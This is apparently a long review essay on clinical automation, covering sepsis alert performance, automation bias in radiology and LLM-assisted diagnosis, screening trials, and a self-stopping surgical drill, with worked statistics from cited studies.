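Automated measurements can also be accurate on average but far off for a single patient. *Clinical Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, a review, describes a test on more than 14,000 scans in which automated ejection fractions were on average only 1.8 percentage points below manual ones. But the range expected to contain about 95% of the differences extended 14.9 points either side of that average difference. When the software reports 40%, a human reader could measure 30% or 55%.

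### How a risk score becomes an alert

A risk score combines many measurements into one estimate of what will happen to a patient, so it could support projection. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical records company Epic Systems, is one of the most widely used. Its second version, released in 2022, uses 66 features of the patient's record and produces a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 30 doesn't mean a 30% chance of sepsis.

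Hospitals that use the model for alerts set a threshold, and when a patient's score crosses it, the doctor gets an alert to consider treating for sepsis. The alert contains less information than the score. For example, at a threshold of 25, a patient who has stayed at 26 since admission sets it off, while one who has climbed from 2 to 24 in an afternoon does not. The alert is also closer to a decision than a displayed score, because someone has already judged that 25 is high enough to act on.

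Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the model on 31,951 hospital visits in the Boston area, using a threshold of 25. It ran silently, so the alerts could not influence anyone's treatment. Sepsis developed in 1,049 visits, a prevalence of 3.3%. The model's sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it flagged beforehand, was 62%. Its specificity, the share of other visits it correctly left alone, was 87.6%. These percentages give roughly the following counts:

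| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 650 | 3,832 | 4,482 |
| No alert | 399 | 27,070 | 27,469 |
| Total | 1,049 | 30,902 | 31,951 |

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who really develop sepsis, here 650 / 4,482, or 14.5%. The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

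The positive predictive value is low because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by about 29 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false alerts than true ones. Using the model only where sepsis is more common may help less than expected, because specificity can be lower in those groups. At a prevalence of 7%, the formula gives a positive predictive value of 27% if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Among patients over 69, prevalence was 7.0%, but specificity fell to 67.8% and the positive predictive value was only 13.7%, presumably because older patients have abnormal results for many other reasons.

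Even the 14.5% figure overstates how well the model performs for the doctor who sees the alerts. It counts each visit once, using the highest score, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Tuttle and colleagues also checked each stay hour by hour to see whether a recent score above the threshold was followed by sepsis within the next eight hours. About 4% were, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

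Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the model's predictions of sepsis became barely better than chance. Patients who later developed sepsis had often set off a false alert earlier, and the mute then blocked the correct one.

### Sepsis alerts in use

The Boston hospitals tested the general version of the model, but a hospital can also have it tuned to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested tuned versions on 227,091 visits at four American health systems. They set each system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At those thresholds, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the model's first version. Staff would have to assess or silence 21 to 35 alerts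 to catch one case that would develop in the next 12 hours.

The thresholds that achieved this ranged from 14 to 37. A score of 30 would set off an alert at the University of Michigan and in Oregon but not at the health systems in Atlanta or Cleveland. A doctor who moves between hospitals can't assume a score means the same thing at each, which limits how much the raw score can add to anyone's understanding.

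### Whether the alerts were news

An alert can improve awareness only if it gives clinicians information they don't already have. Wong and colleagues treated the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture as the moment when clinicians recognised sepsis. In the cases the model detected, its score crossed the threshold a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that moment, depending on the health system.

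Doctors' accounts are much less favourable. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026) surveyed 80 trainee doctors at an American health system about its sepsis alert and an accompanying advice tool. Of the 67 who found at least one of the two tools unhelpful, 68.7% said the alert was redundant because septic patients already had the right orders, and 74.6% said the tools often fired for patients who clearly weren't septic. Hospital doctors interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) likewise said sepsis alerts were rarely accurate and rarely gave them new information.

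Both could be right. A nurse may worry about a patient for hours before a doctor orders a culture, so lead times measured up to the order include hours when someone was already concerned. The trainees' alert appeared when someone opened the patient's chart, which may be long after the score rose. But doctors may remember the alerts that annoyed them better than the one that got them to a patient early.

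The definition of sepsis in Wong and colleagues' study makes the question even harder to answer. A patient counted as a case only if somebody ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so the study missed septic patients whom nobody suspected, for whom an alert would be most valuable. Researchers could measure what the alerts add by asking nurses and doctors at the start of a shift which patients worry them, then counting how many of the true alerts are for other patients.

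Risk scores may rarely surprise the clinicians who use them. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained models on administrative data from 42.9 million admissions. The data included what hospitals charged for on the first day, but no test results. The models predicted deaths in hospital almost as well as published models that used the full record. What doctors order reflects how ill they think the patient is, so a model can predict well largely by relying on their suspicions. Epic's first sepsis model had this flaw, since it used antibiotics as a predictor.

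### Passing on what nurses know

The CONCERN system is designed to use clinicians' suspicions. It measures how often and when nurses assess a patient, since uneasy nurses tend to check more. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, the system turns this pattern into an hourly risk score that the whole team can see. The score may alert the doctor to a concern the nurse already has. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, which describes the design, explains that nurses record their concerns throughout the electronic record, where colleagues rarely read them.

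CONCERN has stronger evidence than the sepsis models. NEJM Journal Watch reports that in a randomised trial published in 2025, covering 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions, 0.55% of patients died in hospital in the units that used it and 0.95% in the others, a difference of one death per 250 patients. The developers hoped to increase the team's situation awareness and planned to test whether they had, but the mortality results don't measure it. Doctors may have understood their patients better, or they may simply have gone to the bedside sooner because a score was high. Going sooner could also have helped them find out what was wrong.

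Sepsis alerts seem to speed up treatment, but it is less clear whether they save lives. A Thai trial described in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that 68% of septic patients received antibiotics within an hour when staff had a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% without it. *Digital innovation in healthcare*, a study of 718,000 patients in England, found that deaths fell in two of the three hospital groups that introduced sepsis screening tools, after adjustment for existing trends.

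The most impressive sepsis figure, an 18.7% relative reduction in deaths associated with an American early warning system, is also the least trustworthy. It comes from comparing patients whose alerts staff confirmed within three hours with patients whose alerts they didn't confirm in that time. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, points out that staff probably respond faster to obvious infections and on well-staffed shifts, either of which could affect survival regardless of the software.

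### Summaries by language models

A doctor with ten minutes can't read a thousand pages of notes, so a summary may give the doctor a better grasp of the case than the full record would. The danger is that the doctor can't tell what the summary left out, such as the start date of a drug.

Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data*, studied summaries of home monitoring data, which are simpler than summaries of medical notes. Sixteen healthcare professionals looked at charts of a year's exercise, sitting time, sleep and blood pressure for invented patients at risk of heart disease, both with and without bullet-point summaries from a language model. They valued the summaries for saving time but worried about relying on them too much and losing skills. The summaries also anchored how they explored the charts, much as the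 tracings anchored the cardiologists.

Afterwards, the researchers generated 35 more summaries with the same model and compared the averages in them with the real data. The mean difference was 4.0% and the median 0.5%, so the averages were mostly accurate. But accurate averages can still mislead. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 120 from January to September and 152 from October, after he stops taking a tablet. A summary that gives his average for the year as 128 is correct but leaves out the rise, which his doctor needs to know about.

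Checking the statements in a summary therefore isn't enough. Researchers would also need clinicians to list the important facts in the full record beforehand. They could then count the facts missing from the summary and weight each by the harm its omission might cause, since one omitted allergy matters more than several wrong dates. They would also have to question doctors about the patient after the doctors had read either the summary or the record. Pakianathan and colleagues intended their study to explore how clinicians use such tools, and it doesn't answer these questions. Fluent, assured writing might also make doctors more likely to accept a wrong summary. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no studies that had tested it directly.

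### The argument for stopping at analysis

Some researchers conclude that it is safer to stop automation at analysis, partly because people in laboratory experiments coped worse with failures when the machine also chose the action. A clinician who has to combine a measurement with everything else about the patient should also notice errors, because a wrong measurement will often conflict with the other findings.

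This assumes that clinicians still examine the underlying data, or at least enough other evidence to notice a conflict. The assumption holds up fairly well for the heart scans. The cardiologists had the video and could correct a tracing in seconds, and they often did, though their changes were small. But clinicians were being observed in both trials, and they may check less carefully in routine practice.

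The evidence on sepsis alerts is harder to interpret. Doctors reject most of them, but this doesn't show that they look at the patient and judge for themselves, because in the Boston data a doctor who dismissed every alert without looking at anything would have been right about 85% of the flagged patients. Checking the score itself is hardly practical, because it combines 66 features. The doctor has to examine the patient instead, up to 35 times for each case of sepsis that develops in the next 12 hours.

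The assumption is weakest for summaries, because people use them to avoid reading the record. A doctor who checked the whole record would save no time. Linking each statement to its source would make false statements easier to catch, but a fact that the summary omits would have no link.

The argument also assumes that a measurement leaves the decision open, but sometimes the measurement largely settles it. If a guideline recommends considering a defibrillator at an ejection fraction of 35% or less, a reading of 34% largely determines whether the doctor considers one. In the Los Angeles trial, the cardiologists' corrections moved 22 of the machine's 1,740 values across the 35% threshold, and 54 of the sonographers' 1,755. A measurement may even be harder to question than a diagnosis. "No heart failure" sounds like an opinion, which a doctor who has just listened to the patient's lungs may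 well dispute, while an ejection fraction of 58% looks like a fact.

Many doctors who act on an ejection fraction have never looked at the ultrasound. They relied on a cardiologist's report before software measured it, so automation changes little for them as long as the cardiologist still watches the video. But nobody watches the video if the hospital sends the software's measurement straight to the ward.

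## Automating decisions: detection marks, triage flags and proposed diagnoses

Software that automates decision selection supplies an answer to the clinical question, such as a mark over a possible tumour, a flag on an urgent scan or a proposed diagnosis. A radiologist who reads a mammogram without the software has to search the whole breast and decide what each shadow is. Once the software has marked a spot, the radiologist can check the mark instead, but a radiologist who only checks marks will miss any cancer the software did not mark.

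Eye tracking suggests that AI support partly shifts radiologists from searching to checking. Gommers and colleagues asked 12 breast radiologists to read 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, with and without AI support. With it, their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, and they spent 5.4 seconds looking at the lesion area instead of 4.4. They took about as long to read each mammogram and told cancers from normal breasts more accurately. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, which is fair when the software marks the right place, but a cancer it fails to mark lies in the part of the breast that now gets less attention.

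### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias means accepting wrong machine output. The clinician may miss something because the machine did not report it (an error of omission) or act on something the machine wrongly reported (an error of commission).

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) give an example of omission in *Automation bias in action*. Ten readers from the British NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with AI software that marked any region with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100. The researchers had chosen the mammograms to include 14 cancers that the software missed. The readers found a median of 71% of these cancers when unaided and 39% when using the software.

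The set also included 14 women without cancer whose mammograms the software had wrongly marked. Readers correctly cleared a median of 39% of these women with the software and 21% without it, so they were not simply obeying the marks. Healthy scepticism could explain this, but so could trust in the software's low scores. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the study, describes a normal mammogram with three marks, two scored at 35 and one at 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when working alone, and two did so with the software. A score of 35 out of 100 may have reassured readers who were already worried about that spot. If so, readers trusted the software whether or not a woman had cancer, and were right to do so only when she did not.

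*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* gives a clearer example of commission. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst, with and without AI marks, some of which were false. One false mark was on an infundibulum, a harmless funnel-shaped widening where an artery branches. Inexperienced readers rated the falsely marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Each group had only three readers, so the differences between groups could easily be due to chance.

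### Why clinicians accept wrong output

The usual explanation is that clinicians who are given an answer seek less information and pay less attention to the information they have. A doctor given a plausible diagnosis may not order the test that would have contradicted it. A radiologist who sees no marks on an image may pass quickly over it when they would otherwise have looked again.

Taib and colleagues' eye tracking partly supports this. When readers looked at cancers the software had missed, they made 0.44 fixations per second, compared with 0.47 when they worked alone. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), Taib attributes the missed cancers to reduced search effort. But the fixation rate fell by only about 6%, while the share of cancers found fell by almost half. Unless the lost fixations were the ones that mattered most, something else must also have contributed.

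The readers may have seen some of the cancers and dismissed them. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a laboratory study, distinguishes searching for a mass from deciding what it is. In one of its experiments, participants were more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign mass when the software had marked the wrong place. The same laboratory has found this effect in some experiments but not others. Checking whether each reader's gaze had rested on the missed cancer would help to show whether the reader had failed to see it or had misjudged it.

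### Deliberately wrong advice

Software often errs on difficult cases, so it is hard to tell how much the software added to the difficulty. Some researchers therefore plant errors in the suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what was supposedly an AI system. Each suggestion was a category on the BI-RADS scale, which grades how suspicious a mammogram looks. Wrong suggestions sharply reduced accuracy at every level of expertise, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2023).

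In a later experiment, Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist in Milan, and his colleagues varied when wrong AI advice appeared. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone and then, at least a month later, with AI suggestions, 30% of which the researchers had secretly shifted by one category. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the radiologists followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when they saw it before deciding. When they saw it afterwards, they changed a correct first impression to match it in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

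The first figure somewhat overstates the effect of the advice, since a radiologist might have chosen the same wrong category without it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, has the same weakness because it counts any answer that matches the wrong advice as automation bias. The second figure is better evidence because those radiologists had already reached the right answer. Neither figure shows how often this happens in a clinic, because half of the mammograms showed cancer and the software was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

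Experience seems to protect radiologists only somewhat from being misled by software. When radiologists in Milan saw wrong advice first, the least experienced followed it in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30.0%, but each group had only two radiologists. The British readers were very experienced and still missed many more cancers with the software. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) found in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* that studies of systems that suggest a single answer have had conflicting results on whether experts show automation bias.

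Doctors can also defer to wrong advice from a language model even when they are free to ignore it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary references. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Three other physicians, who didn't know which group each answer came from, scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

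The physicians with sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with the planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Both groups had sound advice on three of the cases, so if they did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores on the other cases by about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the drop among those who read a wrong recommendation may have been larger. The trial had no comparison group without the model, so it cannot show whether wrong advice is worse than none.

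Doctors also fail to use good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4, an older language model, scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. The physicians with access could have scored much higher by deferring to the model more often, so a campaign against automation bias could do harm if it simply makes doctors more suspicious.

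Evidence from real consultations is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA, tested whether a classifier could distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. The classifier did little better than chance. This is evidence against physicians copying the chatbot's output wholesale, but the trial planted no errors, and occasionally adopting a wrong diagnosis would probably not have changed the overall pattern of the notes.

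### When the software withholds its answer

One proposed remedy is selective prediction, in which the software hides any output that seems likely to be wrong and leaves the decision to the clinician. Developers usually evaluate it by simulation, using doctors' unaided answers for the cases where the software would hide its output. This assumes that doctors behave the same way when they know the software has withheld its answer as when they have no software.

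In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on 259 hospital clinicians in nine American states. They used the records of 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous difficulty in breathing. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting obstruction of the airways), any combination of these or none. The clinicians decided whether to give each patient antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

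Every clinician treated nine patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see the software's score for every disease. The remaining 134 saw most of the scores, but saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of any score the researchers had judged potentially harmful. The researchers knew the true diagnoses and hid every wrong score. To imitate an imperfect system, they also hid some correct scores, which made up about 11% of the hidden scores. The results below cover only decisions for which a score was, or would have been, hidden.

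| | No AI | Potentially harmful scores shown | Those scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given (false positive rate) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments omitted (false negative rate) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores removed almost all of the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra omissions. Overall accuracy was 55%, not significantly different from the 62% without AI, but omissions rose significantly. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in these patients.

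Suppose a patient has both heart failure and pneumonia, and the software reports that heart failure is likely but withholds its score for pneumonia. A doctor who now has an explanation for the breathlessness may give diuretics and think less about infection. Jabbour and colleagues similarly suggest that the diseases displayed come to mind more easily. Clinicians may also have taken a missing score to mean that the software had found nothing, although they had to tick a box confirming that it did not mean this before they could continue.

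Omissions rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision support in practice and by 2 points among those who had. Experience with such tools may teach people how to interpret it when a tool flags nothing. But the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to compare the groups formally.

The unaided cases always came first, so tiredness or boredom could explain part of the decline from the baseline. Neither could explain why the two AI groups made different errors, since both groups saw their AI cases at the same point in the survey. The choice of which scores to hide was also unrealistically good. Real software would not have the correct diagnosis to check against, so it would show some wrong scores and probably hide more correct ones.

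### Better detection in screening trials

Large trials in breast screening have found AI support to be safe, although the reader experiments suggest it is dangerous. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or screening with AI support. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that the software used a risk score to assign each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious findings for them.

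With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and their reading workload was 44% lower. If workload means the number of readings, only about one mammogram in nine still had two readers.

Radiologists could find more cancers overall and still miss more of the dangerous ones. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) therefore reports the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screen and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided to accept an increase of up to 20%, and AI-supported screening narrowly met that limit because the top of the interval was an 18% increase. Sensitivity was 80.5% with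 AI support and 73.8% with standard screening. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so AI-supported screening found more cancers without a higher rate of false alarms.

Detection rose by 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed before the next screen. Some would have grown by then, so finding them early may have helped, while others might never have caused harm. As *Augmentation or erosion?* notes, MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many harmless cancers were treated.

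Support also raised detection in colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In two randomised trials that *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma rose from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. In the first trial, the gain was mostly in small adenomas. (Doctors' performance after they lose such software is a separate matter.)

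These trials don't contradict the experiments, because they measured different things. Taib and colleagues measured what happens to cancers that the software misses, which made up 14 of the 40 cancers in their test set. Good software misses far fewer cancers in a screening programme, and the gains on the cancers it marks can outweigh the losses on the rest. MASAI also compared whole arrangements of people and software, so its results can't show how attentively any one radiologist searched.

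### How a reader can search less and still miss fewer cancers

Better detection doesn't prove that the reader is still looking, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that a reader working alone finds 80% of cancers and the aid finds 90%. Their errors are independent, so the reader working alone would also find 80% of the cancers that the aid misses. The reader always accepts a correct mark.

Let v be the share of the reader's own search that survives when the aid is on. The aid misses 10% of cancers, and the reader now finds 0.8v of those. The share that both miss is:

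joint misses = 0.1 × (1 − 0.8v)

| Reader's situation | Cancers missed |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 20% |
| With the aid, full search (v = 1) | 2% |
| With the aid, half of the search (v = 0.5) | 6% |
| With the aid, no search (v = 0) | 10% |

A reader who only accepts the marks still misses half as many cancers as one who works alone. A trial comparing aided with unaided reading would therefore show a large benefit in every row, but would not reveal that the reader had stopped searching. A reader who uses the marks and also searches fully finds 8 more cancers in every 100 than one who only accepts the marks.

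Taib and colleagues' results give a very rough estimate of v. Working alone, their readers found 71% of the cancers that the software missed. With the software on, they found 39%, or about 55% of their unaided rate. With v = 0.55, the formula gives 5.6% of cancers missed. That value of v comes from a small, artificial test, and the formula's assumption of independent errors probably makes the result too low, because faint cancers are hard for both people and software to detect.

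The reader's search matters much more if the aid gets worse. If the aid's detection rate falls from 90% to 60%, a reader who still searches fully will miss 8% of cancers instead of 2%. A reader who only accepts marks will miss 40% instead of 10%, which is twice as many as with no aid. Paola Clauser, a Viennese radiologist whom Hall quotes, warns that even experienced radiologists might overlook a change in performance after an update to the software or the mammography machine. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its system on a separate set of representative cases.

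### What an unflagged scan tells the reader

Triage software raises a similar problem even though it leaves the diagnosis to the radiologist. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40 of 1,000 head scans show bleeding. The software correctly flags 36 of them and wrongly flags 48 of the other 960.

Of the 84 flagged scans, 43% show bleeding, so it makes sense to read them first. Only four of the other 916 do, so a radiologist who used to find a bleed in one scan out of 25 now finds one in 229 among the unflagged scans. Knowing this is an accurate form of awareness, but people searching images in laboratories tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The four patients whose bleeds the software missed therefore wait longer, and the radiologist who reads their scans may be less suspicious. An experiment could test this by giving radiologists the same scans with and without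 a software-sorted list and measuring how many of the unflagged bleeds they find.

In MASAI, the risk score determined how many radiologists read the mammogram, not just how soon. A low score could remove the second reader, who might have noticed something the first overlooked. The trial's results suggest that removing the second reader was worthwhile with that software and those radiologists, but they don't show that it would be safe with an aid whose low scores were less reliable.

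### "The clinician must confirm"

Many devices come with instructions that a clinician must confirm their output. This step can catch the machine's errors only if the clinician has time to check, has evidence that doesn't come from the machine, and can recognise a wrong answer.

Checking the machine's output takes time. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, the median reading took 25 seconds when the software showed no marks and 34 seconds when it showed four or more. Confirming the output can save time only if the clinician does less than the whole task or someone else stops doing it, which is mainly how MASAI saved work. But more time alone may not protect clinicians from errors in the output. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes for each case, longer than many appointments, and planted errors still lowered their scores.

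A radiologist can check a machine's suggestion against the original mammogram, but a doctor who checks a language model's proposed diagnosis against the same model's summary has no independent evidence. In Pesapane's own experiment, radiologists who saw a wrong suggestion only after their first reading adopted it almost as often as those who saw it beforehand. This result gives little support to his advice, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, to look at the evidence before seeing the machine's answer, which he describes as the available protection that needs the fewest resources. Reading first does at least leave a record of the disagreement if the hospital keeps the first answer.

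Showing marks only on request does not prevent missed cancers either. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, laboratory participants missed 32% of cancers when marks appeared on request and 26% when they appeared automatically. Participants made fewer false alarms when marks appeared on request (17% compared with 30%). With both arrangements, they missed many cancers when a mark was wrong or absent.

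Explanations also come from the machine, so at best they direct attention back to the evidence. When the radiologists in the Milan experiment later read the mammograms with heatmaps showing which areas had most influenced the software, they followed wrong advice about half as often. The heatmaps always came in the last session, so practice may have contributed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites other work in which explanations didn't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increased trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check, which is when confirmation would be most useful.

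Other language models can check a model's proposed diagnosis. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was the average judgement of three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The traffic light would also fail when the rating models made the same mistake as ChatGPT-5.1, and they may catch planted errors more easily than errors that language models tend to share.

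The hardest condition to meet is that the clinician can recognise the machine's error. Consider a yes-or-no question that a clinician answers correctly in 80% of cases and a machine in 95%, with independent errors (again invented figures). In 100 cases they disagree on 23, of which the machine is right in 19 and the clinician in four. A clinician who always defers gets 95 cases right, and one who always overrides gets 80. To do better than the machine, the clinician has to tell the four cases from the 19, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which kind a case is.

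Deferring to the machine is therefore often sensible, especially when the machine is very accurate, and clinicians who confirm a wrong answer may not have been lazy or careless. Requiring clinicians to confirm the machine's answer works best when they have information it lacks, such as what the patient said an hour ago, and worst when both have the same image and the machine reads it better.

Confirmation from AI can make clinicians more confident without making them better informed. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their assessments after seeing AI output. When they changed the category, some said the software had shown them something they had overlooked, while others said they trusted it more than their first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust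 in the software. The added confidence does no harm if the reading is correct, but it doesn't come from looking at the image again.

### Devices that decide alone

Autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease avoids the confirmation problem because nobody expects a clinician to look at the photograph, so the developers have to show that the system is good enough by itself. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of one such system in 900 people with diabetes. The system correctly identified 87.2% of those with the disease and 90.7% of those without it. No specialist reviewed its answers at the point of care, so the trial tested the system much as clinics would use it. A trial of an assistive device would have to include clinicians to be as realistic.

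Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people and 100 have the disease. At those rates, the system would refer 87 of them to an eye specialist, along with 84 people who don't have it. The specialist examines the referred patients afresh and can correct the false alarms. The other 13 patients with the disease are among the 829 people who are sent home with clear results, and no one looks at their photographs again. A careful human reader might catch some of them, but a reader who came to trust the clear results would catch few, and a clinic without an eye specialist may have no suitable reader.

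Staff at such a clinic need to know which diseases the machine checks for, but they don't need to be aware of the blood vessels in the photograph. A patient who reports that a shadow has spread across one eye since the previous day may have a detached retina. A clear result for diabetic eye disease doesn't rule that out, so the doctor still has to send the patient to a specialist, even without having seen the photograph.

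## Automating action: surgical instruments that stop themselves and closed-loop treatment

A machine that automates action implementation changes the treatment itself, for example by switching off a surgeon's drill or turning up a patient's oxygen. In theory, this makes clinicians lose track of how the patient is responding and what the machine is doing. A German group tested this fairly directly in surgery by questioning novices during an operation about what they knew. Closed-loop treatment, in which a machine measures a patient and adjusts the treatment by itself, has had much larger trials, but they mainly measured how patients fared.

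### A drill that stops near the facial nerve

In a mastoidectomy, a surgeon drills infected bone out of the skull behind the ear. The bone surrounds several structures that the drill must not touch, including the facial nerve, the dura (the outer covering of the brain) and the sigmoid sinus (a large vein that drains the brain). To protect these structures, surgeons find them by drilling towards them and stopping in time.

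A system called navigated control takes over part of the surgeon's task of stopping the drill. Before the operation, someone marks on the patient's CT scan the region where drilling is safe. During the operation, a camera tracks the drill while a computer calculates its distance from the edge of that region and switches it off if it reaches the edge. The surgeon still holds the drill, chooses where to cut and sees the bone through a microscope.

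Luz, Manzey and colleagues (2011), in *Auswirkungen von Navigated-Control (NC) Systemen auf die Leistung*, tested the system on 14 medical students and new doctors who had never performed a mastoidectomy. Luz, Mueller and colleagues, in *Automation in Surgery*, describe the same experiment and report excluding three other participants for technical problems or for taking more than three hours. If the system caused the technical problems or the delays, excluding these people makes it look better than it was.

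Each participant practised twice by hand, then operated once with the system and once without it, on different days. Half used the system first. The participants drilled artificial bones printed from patients' scans, with sensors that recorded damage to most of the protected structures. The sigmoid sinus was in its usual place in the practice bones but further out in the test bones, where a drill would reach it sooner.

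Three of the 14 participants drilled into the sigmoid sinus when they worked unaided, and none did with the system. Three injuries are too few to prove much, because even if the system made no difference, all three would occur in the same condition, aided or unaided, a quarter of the time.

The system also had drawbacks. The operation took 100 minutes with it and 64 without. Participants rated their workload at 13.5 out of 20 with the system and 9.3 without, mostly because they were more frustrated (15.0 compared with 6.4). They were also slower to press a pedal when they heard a tone (1,151 milliseconds with the system compared with 1,039 without), which suggests they had less attention to spare. But their heart rates rose less with the system, perhaps because they worried less about hitting something.

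### What the novices knew about the patient

The researchers measured awareness with SAGAT, a method that interrupts a task with questions that have checkable answers. They stopped each participant after the step that opens the antrum, a large air cell in the bone. The participant turned away from the skull and answered four sets of questions.

| Question | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How far was the drill from each of six structures? | Correlation between the estimated and true order of distances (1 is perfect) | 0.51 with the system, 0.47 without; no significant difference |
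| Which steps of the operation have you completed? | Correct answers out of 7 | No significant difference |
| What are the features of this patient's anatomy? | Correct answers out of 3 | 1.00 with the system, 1.64 without |
| How much longer will you need? | Error in minutes | No significant difference |

In a summary elsewhere, the researchers list reduced situation awareness as a drawback of the system, but only the anatomy score supports this. Participants got 14 of 42 anatomy answers right with the system and 23 without it. The difference is significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test, which checks for a loss but not a gain. In a two-sided rank test, Luz and colleagues found only p < 0.10. With four independent measures, chance would produce at least one result significant at the 5% level almost one time in five. Luz and colleagues concluded that they could not yet tell whether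 awareness had suffered.

The anatomy result does fit the theory. Participants had already exposed the dura and the sigmoid sinus when they answered the questions, and with the system they did worst on these two structures. Someone whose drill will stop in time can get by without working out where a vein runs, which they would otherwise need to know to avoid it. But participants ranked their distances from six structures equally well with and without the system, which is hard to explain if they had lost track of where the structures were.

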